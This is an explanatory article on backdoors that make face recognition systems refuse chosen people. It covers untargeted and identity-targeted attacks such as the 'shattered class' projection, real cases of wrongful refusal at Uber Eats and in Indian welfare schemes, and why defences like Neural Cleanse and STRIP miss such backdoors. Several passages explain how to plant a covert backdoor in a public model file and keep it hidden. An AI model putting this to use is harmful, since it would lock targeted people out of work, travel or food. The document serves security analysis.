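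When a targeted backdoor has a strong trigger, the network gives the wrong name a high probability, so the system doesn't reject the wearer. If the trigger is weaker, as the printed squares seem to have been, the target's probability may fall below the limit without the right name's probability rising above it. The impersonation then fails, but the system still refuses the wearer.

Face matchers can already reject a face, because they accept one only if its embedding is within a threshold distance of a stored template. The nearest equivalent of CUBA's flat probabilities would be an embedding far from every template.

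### From ten kinds of picture to a new employee

CUBA was tested on digits, traffic signs and small photographs of everyday things, using classifiers that had seen every class in training, so its 99.79% should not be read as a refusal rate for faces. The attacker also controlled the whole training process, including the images and the loss, so someone who could only poison the data could not carry out the attack in this form.

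CUBA's trigger is another obstacle because an employee can't wear it. A second network, trained together with the classifier, produces the trigger by faintly altering the whole picture, in a different way for each picture. The attacker would need software between the camera and the classifier to apply it, and anyone with that access could block the employee's picture more simply. The useful part of CUBA for a physical denial attack is its loss, which has yet to be shown to work with something like a lanyard.

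Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that closed-set attacks worked in simple classification but performed poorly in open-set face recognition, which uses embeddings instead of classes. They proposed a new loss to make backdoors work there, with one part that preserves normal behaviour and another that teaches the response to the trigger.

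This doesn't necessarily contradict the success that Le Roux and colleagues had with poisoned data alone. The conventional attacks in the 2025 comparison used classifiers trained to distinguish between 5 and 100 people, and the resulting systems recognised even clean faces poorly. Le Roux's team continued training working extractors on a set with thousands of people. The difficulty may therefore come more from turning a small classifier into an extractor than from open-set recognition itself. But both groups measured whether the trigger leads to a match with the attacker's chosen identity or with other wearers. A trigger that fails this test might still move a face away from its own template, so a poor result for impersonation doesn't rule out denial.

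The closest attack to an untargeted backdoor on an extractor is Le Roux and colleagues' attempt to create a "master face", a triggered face that matches many enrolled people who don't wear the trigger. In one version, they added the trigger to random training pictures and shuffled the names, so that the trigger wasn't linked to any particular person. The attack mostly failed. Tested alone, none of the master-face extractors matched triggered faces with other people's clean faces more than 15.2% of the time.

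Triggered faces of different people did match one another, however, in 95.5% to 100% of pairs on extractors trained with shuffled names. The random labels had gathered the faces in one region of the embedding space rather than scattering them, much as the earlier classifier attack had gathered its pictures in one class. The effect was weaker in a complete system, where 2.4% to 61.4% of the triggered pairs that reached the extractor matched, depending on the trigger.

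In the isolated tests, the extractors treated people with the trigger almost as if they were all the same stranger. A door would normally refuse a stranger, unless the embedding kept enough of the wearer's own face to match her template. The same doubt would apply if an attacker trained an extractor with CUBA's loss. Equal probabilities for thousands of wrong people might produce one shared embedding rather than thousands of different errors. If so, a wearer without a badge could get in whenever somebody had enrolled with the trigger on.

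## Can a backdoor refuse one chosen person without any trigger object?

A backdoor can use the victim's own face as the trigger, so she always has it with her and can't pass it to anyone else. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, built a backdoor that responds to ordinary pictures of one person, with no added object, pattern or lighting. They call it a "shattered class" because the class is the set of all pictures of that person, and after the attack hardly any two of them match.

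The attack should raise the target's false non-match rate to nearly 100% and barely change anyone else's. A person's false non-match rate is the share of pairs of their pictures that the system fails to match.

### Removing the axis of a cone

A good extractor gives all pictures of one person embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. These embeddings form a narrow cone from the origin, and the cones of different people point in different directions. The matcher compares only the directions of embeddings, not their lengths, for instance by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

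To shatter a class, the attacker averages the target's embeddings to find the axis of her cone and then removes that axis from every embedding the network produces. If c is the axis, with length one, and e is an embedding, the new embedding is

e′ = e − (e · c) c

The subtraction removes the part of e that lies along c. For the target, this is the part all her pictures share, so only the small differences between them remain. These differences point in all directions. They are short vectors, but the matcher ignores length and treats them like any other embeddings.

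In a three-dimensional example, the target's cone points along the third coordinate, so the attack sets that coordinate to zero for everybody.

| Person | First picture | Second picture | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0.30, 0, 0.954) | (0, 0.30, 0.954) | 0.91 | 0 |
| Colleague | (0.954, 0.30, 0) | (0.954, 0, 0.30) | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The target's pictures become (0.30, 0, 0) and (0, 0.30, 0), which are at right angles. The colleague's become (0.954, 0.30, 0) and (0.954, 0, 0), which match slightly better than before because the attack happened to delete one of the differences between them.

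Zehavi and colleagues illustrated the same effect with real data. They trained a small network to reduce each image of a handwritten digit to three numbers, then removed the axis of one digit. The embeddings of that digit scattered around a whole circle, while the other nine digits stayed reasonably well clustered.

### Why other people still match

In three dimensions, only three cones can be at right angles to one another, so most people's cones would lie partly along the target's axis. FaceNet, the extractor in the main experiments, produces embeddings with 512 numbers, and a space with that many dimensions can hold a huge number of almost perpendicular cones. The squared component of a random unit vector along c averages 1/512, so the attack removes about 0.2% of the squared length of a typical stranger's embedding.

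A formula from Zehavi and colleagues, slightly rearranged, covers both the target and everyone else. If two embeddings of length one have the same component h along c, and the cosine between them is s, the attack changes the cosine to

s′ = 1 − (1 − s) / (1 − h²)

For the target in the example, s is 0.91 and h is 0.954, so s′ is 0. The next table applies the formula to pairs of pictures that start with a cosine of 0.70. These values are invented for illustration.

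| Component along the removed axis (h) | Cosine after the attack |
|---|---|
| 0.04, a typical stranger | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 0.84, the target | About 0 |

With a threshold of 0.4, a clean system would already be close to confusing the target with someone at a cosine of 0.50, perhaps a sister. In this example, even she would still match her own template, but by a smaller margin. A poorer pair of her pictures that started at a cosine of 0.50 would fall to 0.33 and no longer match, so a close relative of the target might be refused a few more times than before.

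### Ten celebrities

The main experiments used two versions of FaceNet, one trained on the VGGFace2 face dataset and the other on CASIA-WebFace. For each attack, Zehavi and colleagues used 90% of the target's pictures to find the axis and the rest for testing. They measured accuracy for other people on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test with 3,000 matching and 3,000 mismatched pairs, and on SLLFW, a harder version whose mismatched pairs show people who look alike. They chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the part of each test set that they weren't testing on. Each row below averages 100 attacks on randomly chosen people. The figures come from the June 2024 revision of the paper.

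| Test set | FaceNet trained on | Target's pairs that no longer match | Accuracy for other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | VGGFace2 | 97.41% | 99.32%, down from 99.35% |
| LFW | CASIA-WebFace | 97.67% | 98.33%, up from 98.30% |
| SLLFW | VGGFace2 | 99.48% | 94.69%, down from 94.85% |
| SLLFW | CASIA-WebFace | 99.53% | 92.68%, down from 92.75% |

Zehavi and colleagues then chose ten celebrities as targets, expecting them to be the hardest to hide because face collections contain so many pictures of famous people. With one backdoor installed at a time, between 97.02% and 98.31% of the pairs of photos of the targeted celebrity failed to match. Accuracy for other people fell by less than 0.05 percentage points in seven of the ten cases and by 0.10 points at worst.

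With all ten backdoors in the same model, no celebrity's rate fell by more than 1.01 points, and the lowest was 96.39%. Accuracy for other people dropped by 0.48 points, from 99.35% to 98.87%, or about 29 extra errors in 6,000 pairs. The ten backdoors' separate losses add up to only 0.28 points. Some of the loss may come from the backdoors working as intended, since LFW also contains celebrities and only the experiments with random targets excluded people who appear in it.

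The backdoor accounts for nearly all of the 97% to 98% failure rate, unless the celebrities' pictures were much harder to match than those in LFW. The clean model's 99.35% accuracy on LFW means 39 errors in 6,000 pairs. Even if all 39 were missed matches, it would have missed only 1.3% of the 3,000 matching pairs. An ordinary face, unlike the small patch in Le Roux and colleagues' tests, should also pass the detector and the liveness check, although Zehavi and colleagues tested only the extractor and the matcher.

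The higher rates on SLLFW come with a stricter threshold, which its look-alike pairs require. An operator who tightens the threshold to keep impostors out would therefore make this backdoor slightly more effective.

About 2% to 3% of the celebrities' pairs still matched. If the leftovers pointed in random directions in 511 dimensions, the cosine between two of them would typically be within about 0.04 of zero and almost never reach a threshold such as 0.4. Some of the leftovers must have something in common, perhaps the same pose or lighting. This could weaken the attack at an office door where the employee enrolled looking straight into the same camera under the same lamp. Zehavi and colleagues used collected photographs, so their rates may not carry over to such a door.

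Retries also help the target a little. If each attempt had a 2.5% chance of matching, ten independent attempts would give her about a 22% chance of getting in. Real attempts are less independent, so her chance would be lower.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the model file and some pictures of the target, but does not have to go near the gate. Zehavi and colleagues assume that the attacker has no training data, no pictures of anyone else and no knowledge of the threshold or of who will enrol. The last layer of an extractor is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so the attacker can build the projection into that matrix. This takes almost no computing time and adds no layers.

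An earlier attack took much more work than the method of Zehavi and colleagues, which calculates the change to the weights directly. Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, also used a person's own face as the trigger, but to get an impostor accepted as an enrolled user. They changed random subsets of weights by random amounts, tested each altered network on a set of pictures, kept the best one and repeated the process. Zehavi and colleagues put its average success rate at only about 37%.

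The experiments used nine tenths of each person's pictures, so they don't show how few would be enough. A rough calculation suggests that an attacker would need only a few. Suppose that any two pictures of the target have a cosine of 0.70 and that the differences between pictures are at right angles to one another. If the attacker removes the direction of a single picture, the cosine between two new pictures falls to 0.41. Removing the average of five lowers it to 0.16, well below a threshold of 0.4. Real differences between pictures overlap more than this, so the true number may be higher, but it probably isn't in the hundreds.

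The target doesn't have to appear in the training data either, because an extractor gives any new face a cone of its own.

Zehavi and colleagues imagine an attacker who downloads a public model, alters its last layer and uploads it again as a "fine-tuned" version. The change would look normal because developers often fine-tune a model by retraining only its last layers. The edit leaves a trace in the weights, but the researchers also describe a way to hide it. Anyone who downloaded the file and kept that layer would install the backdoor without knowing whom it targets.

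An intruder could also replace the model file on a system already in use. The stored templates would then come from the clean model and the new embeddings from the altered one, but the attack would probably still work, judging by the geometry. In the three-dimensional example, the cosine between the target's old template (0.30, 0, 0.954) and her new embedding (0, 0.30, 0) is 0, while the colleague's stays at 0.95. Nobody else would need to re-enrol, so the replacement would not cause a wave of complaints that could expose it.

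### From anonymity to exclusion

Zehavi and colleagues describe the shattered class as benefiting the person it hides. In their anonymity attack, a wanted man passes an airport camera without setting off an alarm. In their unlinkability attack, the system fails to match images of the same man from cameras on different street corners.

The same error keeps a person out at a staff entrance, where she needs the match to get in. The attacker doesn't need her consent or knowledge, because he can work from pictures found online. Someone with access to the file could use the method against a particular employee, traveller or account holder.

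She would have few ways around the refusal. Border officers may ask a traveller to remove glasses or a hat, which would defeat many physical triggers, but this attack responds to her face itself. Another gate with the same model would refuse her too. If staff enrolled her again, the altered network would produce her new template, which would be no more likely to match. A door that identifies people by face alone, without badges, would probably refuse her as well, since what remains of her features should be far from everyone else's templates. However, the experiments only compared pairs of images and didn't test a search across many templates.

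Staff could easily mistake the targeted person for someone the system handles badly, like Greg Fiumara at the airport kiosks. If 1,000 employees each try an office door once a day and the system wrongly refuses 1% of genuine attempts, the operator would see about ten refusals on a normal day and eleven with the backdoor. A count for each person would show that one employee was being refused almost every time.

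### Merging two people

Zehavi and colleagues also describe a "merged classes" backdoor, which makes two people match each other. The attacker finds the axes of both people's cones and removes the difference between them, c₁ − c₂, so that the cones overlap. In one test, the system matched pictures of Morgan Freeman with those of Scarlett Johansson 98.47% of the time. For randomly chosen pairs of people, the average with the VGGFace2 model was 94.82% on LFW and 77.48% on SLLFW, so a stricter threshold makes this backdoor less effective.

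Merging is meant for impersonation, but it can also cause refusals. When the two original cones are at right angles, the projection widens both. If two pictures of the same person had a cosine of 0.70, it drops to about 0.40, which may be too low for a match. Zehavi and colleagues add a stretching step that narrows the merged cone again, and an attacker who left it out might sometimes cause the system to reject both people.

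A successful merge would itself deny service in a system that looks for duplicates, such as the social service that is open only to people who have not yet enrolled. If an attacker merged a new applicant with somebody already in the database, the system would find a match and turn the applicant away. A shattered class would have the opposite effect and let the same person enrol twice. The experiments did not test either case, but both follow from how such a service uses a match.

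### Tests since 2023

A later implementation on the same extractor, FaceNet, supports the result. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) applied the attack to test a way of detecting it, and reported in *WIP*, a working draft for a security workshop, that shattering 40 people in one model lowered accuracy for everyone else by about 3 percentage points. With too many targets, the attack began to fail and the model again matched some of the targets' pictures. After the attack, the angles between a target's pictures ranged from 0 to 180 degrees, which fits the small share of celebrity pairs that still matched. An attacker can therefore lock out a handful of people with little risk of being noticed, but probably not a whole department.

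FaceNet dates from 2015, and other extractors seem to be harder targets. Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025), in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, examined several leading pretrained systems and found that their embeddings lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, which weakened the attack.

The geometry suggests why. If the leftovers varied in only 20 dimensions (an invented figure), about 4% of random pairs would reach a cosine of 0.4 by chance, whereas in 511 dimensions practically none would. With fewer dimensions, a stranger would also have a larger component along the removed axis, so the attack would do more damage to other people's matches. But Bowditch and colleagues call this natural protection a weak defence and propose a way for the attacker to overcome it, so an operator can't assume that a newer extractor is safe.

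Some of the most closely related recent work has a benign purpose. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of some data from a trained model, for example after a person asks a company to delete their pictures. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) applies this to a single identity by scattering the person's embeddings, much as happens in a shattered class. It also reports that existing approximate unlearning methods have trouble breaking up the cluster that a person's pictures form.

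Some forms of forgetting would still let a person in after she enrolled again. *CURE* (2025), an unlearning method that works without identity labels, aims to move the embeddings of forgotten pictures far from their original positions while leaving other people's in place. It could do this by moving a person's whole cone of embeddings elsewhere. Her old template would then stop matching, but if she enrolled again, her new pictures would match one another and the system would accept her. If her class were shattered instead, she would have no cone, so her new pictures would not match one another even after she enrolled again.

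*Damnatio Memoriae* (2026) comes closer to measuring refusal. It studies "adversarial forgetting", in which a change to the model makes it reject comparisons it would otherwise accept, and measures the effect at the system's operating threshold in both one-to-one verification and open-set identification. It describes backdoors, by contrast, as making a system accept what it should reject. That description fits impersonation backdoors, but a shattered-class backdoor causes the same kind of rejection as adversarial forgetting. If operators offer forgetting as a service, they will need to check who is making each request, because someone could lock an employee out by filing a deletion request in her name, without tampering with the system.

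## How does the harm of a refusal differ from that of a break-in?

Denial and impersonation backdoors can both do harm through one wrong decision by the matcher, but the consequences differ at almost every point.

| | Break-in | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses? | The owner of the account, building or data | The refused person, and the operator if staff have to step in |
| What does the attacker gain? | Access, and whatever it leads to | Somebody's absence or delay |
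| How many successes does it take? | Often one | Several in a row, or one at the right moment |
| Does the victim notice? | Perhaps not for months | At once, but without seeing the cause |
| Does the operator notice? | The entry looks normal | The refusal looks like an ordinary error |
| Can the operator undo the damage? | It can block further access but can't recall copied data | It can restore access and repay money but not lost time |
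| What evidence remains? | An entry under a name, which its owner may dispute | A failed attempt, perhaps without a picture |

### One success or several

An attacker usually needs only one acceptance to break in. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* tested printed patterns that let their wearers pass as an insider who had enrolled with the same pattern. On three face recognition devices, the attackers could reposition the pattern up to three times, and a single acceptance counted as a success. They succeeded 42%, 100% and 20% of the time. An insider who sold copies of the pattern could let in many people after enrolling once.

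With a refusal, further tries help the victim, because a single acceptance lets her in. Suppose that the trigger works with probability p on each try and that the tries are independent. Over n tries, the attacker's chances are

break-in = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

lockout = pⁿ

| Chance that the trigger works on one try | Break-in within three tries | Lockout on all three tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
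| 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% |

An unreliable trigger is therefore much more useful for breaking in than for keeping someone out. The difference is smaller when repeated attempts aren't independent, as with a backdoor that responds to the victim's own face.

An attacker who can choose the moment needs fewer refusals to do serious harm. Being locked out for five minutes matters little on a normal morning, but it could make a candidate lose her place in an exam that starts on time. Otherwise, a refusal does serious harm mainly when it keeps happening or when the person has no other way in.

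### Who notices, and what there is to investigate

The victim of a break-in may not notice it. In the attack that Cole and colleagues tested, four or five photos of the attacker are mixed with a similar number of the user's own when she signs up for a web service. The system then accepts both people. Her own logins still work, so the attacker can follow her activity for as long as he likes, or buy things in her name if she doesn't check her orders and card statements.

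A refused person knows at once that something is wrong, but she sees only a closed door or a message that her face doesn't match. Bad light would produce the same message. The operator sees a failed attempt only if the software records it, and the software may not keep a picture when the detector finds no face.

The record of a break-in is also easier to challenge than the record of a refusal. After a break-in, the log shows an entry under a particular name, and the person with that name may be able to prove she was elsewhere. A wrongful refusal leaves no such contradiction, so to discover it, somebody has to find the picture from the failed attempt and compare it with the template.

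### A phone and a border gate

If a backdoor makes a phone refuse its owner's face, she loses a few seconds typing her passcode. An impostor who unlocked the same phone could read her messages and perhaps reach her bank account. The break-in is clearly worse on a phone, as long as the owner remembers her passcode and nobody is watching her type it.

At a staffed border gate, the same refusal makes the traveller wait. AOL's *Electronic passport spoofing flagged up in watchdog report* (2018) describes how British officers watch the electronic passport gates and send anyone the gates reject to a staffed desk. *An inspection of ePassport gates* (2022), by Neal, the UK's chief inspector of borders, reports that operating rules forbid opening the gates without two officers present, one to monitor them and one to handle referrals. An attacker trying to stop one particular traveller would therefore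 achieve little, unless the traveller had a connection to catch.

Refusing everybody would do more damage. In a hall where the gates handle 1,000 passengers an hour and the desks can handle 150 (both figures are invented), a trigger in the lighting that made every gate refuse every face for an hour would leave 850 people waiting. The desks would need more than five hours to process them, even if nobody else arrived.

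Something similar happened during the pandemic, when Border Force turned the gates off and checked everyone by hand because the gates couldn't process the health forms that passengers had to fill in. Neal reports long queues, even though far fewer people were travelling. Checking the forms also took time, so switching to manual checks without them would probably cause less delay.

### When the face check is the only way in

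A remote service may have no staffed desk or passcode to fall back on when face recognition rejects a user. The best-documented cases of such refusals come from delivery work in Britain and welfare in India. They involve ordinary errors and disputed decisions, not attacks, but they show how a refusal can harm someone who depends on the service.

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in November 2019. The app required selfies, which Microsoft software or human reviewers compared with his profile picture. Uber cut off his access on 30 April 2021, and he got it back 139 days later, on 16 September. *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022), a preliminary judgment from the Employment Tribunals, records both sides' accounts. Manjang said that Uber accused him of sharing his account, then told him less than three hours later that he had failed a face check. He asked for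 a person to look at the photos, and Uber replied that the deactivation stood.

Uber said that the software had never rejected him, and that he had passed all 36 of his computer checks and six of the seven checks by human reviewers. The exception was a dark selfie from December 2020. Uber said that four login attempts in late April 2021 triggered the lockout, because their times and locations suggested that more than one person was using his account. The judge saw no documents about these logins and allowed the claim to proceed. Both sides accepted that Uber had given him the wrong reasons at the time.

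The case never reached a full hearing. Uber settled without admitting liability, according to *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*, a set of slides from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the British watchdog that helped to pay for his claim. It therefore remains uncertain how far a face check caused the lockout.

When Uber first reviewed Manjang's case, the December selfie was no longer available, for privacy reasons. Uber later recovered it and decided that it probably did show him. The support staff who answered his messages had no access to the face-check records. If a backdoor had caused the rejection, that selfie would have been the obvious place to look for a trigger, but the support staff could not have opened it.

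Under Uber's rules at the time, a second failed check led to deactivation, however long after the first, unless the courier won an appeal. An attacker might therefore have needed only two failures to put a courier out of work. But Uber said that three human reviewers looked at every selfie the software rejected, so a backdoor in the software shouldn't have been enough by itself.

A lockout can also make it harder to complain. Sadique, a courier whom Uber had blocked, told Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2022) that the company had also blocked his phone number and email address. Uber said that its checks included "robust human review". BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that the chair of the equality watchdog said Manjang had no warning of the deactivation and no effective way to challenge the technology.

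The stakes are higher in India, where pregnant women and nursing mothers have had to pass a face check since July 2025 to collect rations from the country's main child nutrition programme. A worker at a local centre photographs the woman with a phone, and the software compares the picture with the one in Aadhaar, the national biometric ID system. In *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, the journalist Rizwan (2026) describes Renu (not her real name), a mother of two whose Aadhaar picture was eight years old. The software didn't recognise her, and she couldn't complete the other verification step because the one-time code went to a phone her husband had with him in Delhi. The programme removed her from its rolls ten weeks after she gave birth.

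Another woman, nine months pregnant and anaemic, had gone without rations for four months. She travelled twice to a government office to update her picture, and both times staff told her that the server was down.

It is hard to say how many people the face check itself excluded. According to government figures, 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible people (59%) had received rations through the system by the end of 2025, although Rizwan gives 52.7%. Some of the others never reached the face check because they couldn't receive the code that comes before it, and some centres had no food to hand out for two months.

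Officially, people in this position have another way to get access. India's ID authority had told agencies years earlier to use alternative mechanisms when authentication fails, as Biometric Update's *UIDAI reiterates essential services cannot be denied for lack of Aadhaar number* reported. In February 2026, the nutrition programme added a limited alternative that lets pregnant women and nursing mothers register with other documents, such as a voter card, with a supervisor's approval.

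### Ordinary errors as cover

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* includes a survey of 80 volunteers, 73 of whom had used face recognition. Of those 73 users, 35 (47.95%) said a system had mistaken them for someone else at least once, and 59 (80.82%) said one had failed to recognize them at least once.

The paper contrasts these figures with vendors' claims of more than 99% accuracy, but both could be true, because the survey asked whether an error had ever happened. If a system wrongly refuses 1% of attempts at random, about 81% of users will have been refused at least once after 165 attempts. Somebody who unlocks a phone 20 times a day makes that many attempts in just over a week. The survey was small and relied on memory, so it is better evidence that refusals are familiar to users than of how often they occur.

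That familiarity helps an attacker, because people already have innocent explanations for a failed check. When the check fails at an Indian ration centre, the worker asks the woman to take off her headscarf, wipe her face or stand in the doorway where the light is better. After ten minutes, the phone's face check may succeed. If the headscarf had carried a trigger, the worker would have had it removed without knowing, and would probably blame the light for the earlier failures.

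A high error rate makes an attack harder to find even in careful records. If a system wrongly refuses 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, four refusals in a row would happen by chance about once in 100 million sets of four attempts. Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026) reports that 69.11% of face authentication requests for welfare schemes in the Indian state of Rajasthan succeeded between January and April 2025. At that rate, four failures in a row would happen about once in 110 sets. Among 100,000 people who each tried four times, about 900 would fail every time without any attack.

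Both calculations are rough. Officials pointed out that the Rajasthan figures include repeated attempts by the same people, so they don't give the share of people who fail. Because a face that fails once is more likely to fail again, the true number of long runs of failures is probably higher in both places. An operator in Rajasthan who looked for people with several failures in a row would find the victim of a backdoor among hundreds of elderly people whose faces had changed since they enrolled.

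Refused people sometimes disappear from the records. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors wanted the dashboard to show 100% completion and told them to remove women who repeatedly failed the check and replace them with others who could pass. Each removal would make the failure rate look better. A refusal can also free a place for another woman, so an attacker could gain from causing one.

Operators may also track the two kinds of error differently. At British airports, the Home Office records "control breaches", in which a gate lets somebody through in error, and its data suggest that they are rare. Staff log faults and incidents at the gates by hand, and Neal found these logs so poorly kept that patterns were hard to identify. The Home Office says it also has a central system that it considers accurate. Outsiders can't easily check how many travellers the gates reject. When a travel blog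 asked for the figures, the authorities withheld them, saying that publication could prejudice crime prevention and immigration control, according to Economy Class and Beyond's *Investigation UK ePassport gates some interesting numbers and interesting data withheld* (2019).

### Is a refusal the lesser harm?

Cole and colleagues rank a break-in as worse than a refusal, which seems right for the web accounts they were writing about. A user who can't log in with her face can usually reset a password or call the company, and her account is intact when she gets back in. An intruder can spend her money and publish messages under her name.

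A refusal can do more harm than a break-in when people depend on a service and have no alternative. Rajasthan pays poor elderly people a pension of 1,500 rupees a month, and they must prove once a year that they are still alive. A false acceptance might let a family collect a dead relative's pension until the next annual check, costing the state up to 18,000 rupees. A wrongful refusal could take the same amount from a living pensioner. According to activists quoted by the Pulitzer Center, only people whose whole family earns less than 48,000 rupees a year qualify, so the pensioner would lose more than a third of the most her family can earn while she remains eligible.

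Some of the harm from a refusal can't be undone. The Wire's *Digital exclusion poor elderly face the brunt of Aadhaar based authentication errors* describes a woman named Oram who got no food rations or pension for the last 16 months of her life after biometric authentication failed. The failure seems to have involved her fingerprints, but losing these benefits through a face check would have hurt her just as much. Tyagi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls exclusion a "foreseeable consequence" of making welfare depend on a technology that can't work perfectly for everyone.

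A refusal or a miss can also disable a safety function. If a car's pedestrian detector misses somebody, the car may not brake, and the pedestrian has no fallback. The risk is less direct at an airport, where some of the officers around the gates look for trafficked children and other vulnerable travellers. Neal reports that when airports withdrew the staff who direct passengers, border officers had to manage the queues themselves. Many false refusals at once could similarly draw officers away from looking for vulnerable travellers.

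Finally, a refusal can be the first step of a break-in, because it pushes the user towards another way of logging in. An attacker might make a phone refuse its owner in a crowded bar, watch her type the passcode and then steal the phone. The passcode is weaker than the face because somebody nearby can read it and use it later, even if it is no easier to guess than the face is to imitate. A single guess at a four-digit code, which has 10,000 possibilities, is about as likely to succeed as a stranger's face on a phone with a false match rate of one in 10,000.

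This argument is limited because an attacker doesn't need a backdoor if the passcode or one-time code is always available. He can go straight to it. Denial helps him only if the alternative becomes available after a failed face check, if he needs the victim to use it where he can watch or trick her, or possibly if repeated refusals persuade the operator to loosen the threshold or switch off the face check. This is inference, since the experiments by Zehavi and colleagues and by Le Roux and colleagues didn't test what happens after a refusal.

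Some evidence suggests that operators see alternatives to face recognition as weaker. In Rajasthan, one-time codes worked more than 90% of the time, far more often than face recognition. But the department that pays the pensions didn't consider them reliable enough, because relatives could keep collecting a pension after the pensioner died. A code proves only that somebody has the phone. Renu's husband, for example, could have read her code in Delhi while she stood at the ration centre without it.

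Not relying on codes makes fraud harder, but it leaves fewer options for people whose faces don't match. The Pulitzer Center describes Ghisi Devi, a bedridden pensioner of about 90. Her fingers were too bent for a fingerprint scanner and she had no phone linked to her ID, so she depended on the face check. It failed repeatedly in her dark room and accepted her for another year only after her grandson carried her out into the sun.

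## Do existing backdoor defences catch denial backdoors?

Many existing defences probably miss denial backdoors because they search for traces of impersonation. To let an impostor in, a backdoor has to link a trigger to one particular name, and a defender can look for that link in the model, its outputs or its training data. A denial backdoor may leave no such trace, because it only has to stop the model from matching a face to the right name.

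The direct evidence comes mainly from CUBA, a backdoor that makes an image classifier give varying wrong answers, and from backdoors that disable object detectors. In both cases, the researchers who designed the attack also chose and ran the defences. Tests of face-recognition defences have mostly used impersonation attacks.

### A label that is too easy to reach

Neural Cleanse, a detection method from 2019, computes the smallest pattern that makes a classifier give a particular label to any picture, and repeats this for every label. In a clean classifier these patterns tend to be similar in size, but a backdoor lets a smaller pattern produce its target label. If nine labels need patterns of 90 to 110 pixels and the tenth needs only 15 (invented figures), the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor. The method expresses this gap as an anomaly index and treats an index above 2 as a warning.

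Neural Cleanse did not detect CUBA, whose anomaly index stayed below 2 on all three image datasets that Wu and Zhang tested. They attribute this to the trigger, a faint change spread over the whole image, because Neural Cleanse works poorly on large or scattered patterns. A targeted backdoor with the same trigger might therefore have evaded detection too.

An untargeted backdoor should defeat the method even if its trigger is a simple sticker, because it makes no label easier to reach than the others. A defender could instead search for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give any wrong answer. But some patterns also cause clean networks to misclassify many pictures, so the defender would need a clean model of the same kind to judge how small a pattern must be to be suspicious.

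Some backdoors that cause refusals do have a target label. The coloured square that Pasquini and Böhme tested gave nearly everyone the same wrong name. Neural Cleanse should be able to find a backdoor like that, because the square is small and leads to a single label.

An open-set extractor has no class labels for a defence to search through. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* tested Neural Cleanse and a pruning method only on closed-set celebrity recognition, not on verification, because both methods need a target label. A defender could instead search for a pattern that brings different people's embeddings together. This might expose the backdoors from Le Roux's team that moved everyone wearing the trigger to one region of the embedding space, including the version with shuffled names, but it would miss a backdoor that scattered the wearers'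 embeddings.

A newer method by Karayalçin and colleagues makes a similar assumption but needs only the model's weights and about a minute per model. It applies to vision transformers, a type of network that processes a picture as a set of small patches. For each class, the method multiplies the weights that produce the class's score by weights from the early layers, and counts how many of the results are large. It then compares the two highest counts:

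Z = (s₁ − s₂) / σ

where s₁ is the highest count, s₂ the second highest and σ the standard deviation of all counts except the highest. A Z above 3 points to a backdoor. The method easily found two attacks with triggers that are hard to see, but it failed on patches. Karayalçin and colleagues tested only targeted attacks. If a backdoor favoured all wrong classes equally, s₁ and s₂ would be close together and Z would be low.

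### Answers that stay the same

STRIP tests each picture as it arrives. It lays random patterns over the picture and checks how much the classifier's answers vary. An ordinary picture soon becomes hard to recognise, whereas a strong trigger keeps pulling the answer towards its target. The measure is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. With ten classes, a classifier that gives 97% to one class and divides the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. If it spreads its probability evenly over nine classes, the entropy is 3.17 bits. STRIP treats low values as suspicious.

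CUBA's loss pushes the classifier towards the second case. In Wu and Zhang's tests on small photographs and traffic signs, the entropy of triggered pictures overlapped with that of clean ones or was higher. They attribute this to the attack's untargeted effect, which is convincing given that loss. A defender could add an upper limit on entropy, but it would miss the triggered pictures in the overlap and might reject blurred pictures of legitimate users.

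A more basic problem with using STRIP at a door is that it can raise an alarm but can't recover the right answer. If the system responds by rejecting the picture, it keeps out an impostor, as the operator wants, but it also keeps out the victim of a denial backdoor, so even a correct alarm produces the refusal the attacker wanted. False alarms add more refusals. *From Detection to Correction* reports that STRIP lowers accuracy on clean pictures by about 2%.

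SentiNet also starts from a single picture. It finds the region that most influenced the answer, cuts it out and pastes it onto other pictures. If most of them now receive the same label, the region probably contains a trigger. Maps of the influential regions looked much the same for CUBA's triggered pictures as for clean ones. Wu and Zhang say this is because the trigger covers the whole picture and has no fixed target.

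Only the second reason would apply to a patterned lanyard. SentiNet might well find the lanyard, but pasting it onto other people's pictures would produce many different wrong names instead of one. A defender could count how many people are no longer identified correctly, and compare that with the result of pasting on a plain patch of the same size, since covering part of a face also causes errors. Wu and Zhang did not test this modified method.

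The experiments therefore don't show how much being untargeted helps CUBA evade detection. Training the classifier with CUBA's loss and a fixed sticker, then rerunning all three methods, would separate the effect of being untargeted from the effect of the trigger.

### Neurons that only the backdoor uses

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The defender runs clean pictures through the network and deletes neurons that stay inactive, on the assumption that some of them serve only the backdoor. The defender then fine-tunes the network by training it a little further on clean pictures. One of the test cases in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) was a face classifier that gave the same name to anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses. Before the defence, this attack succeeded 100% of the time.

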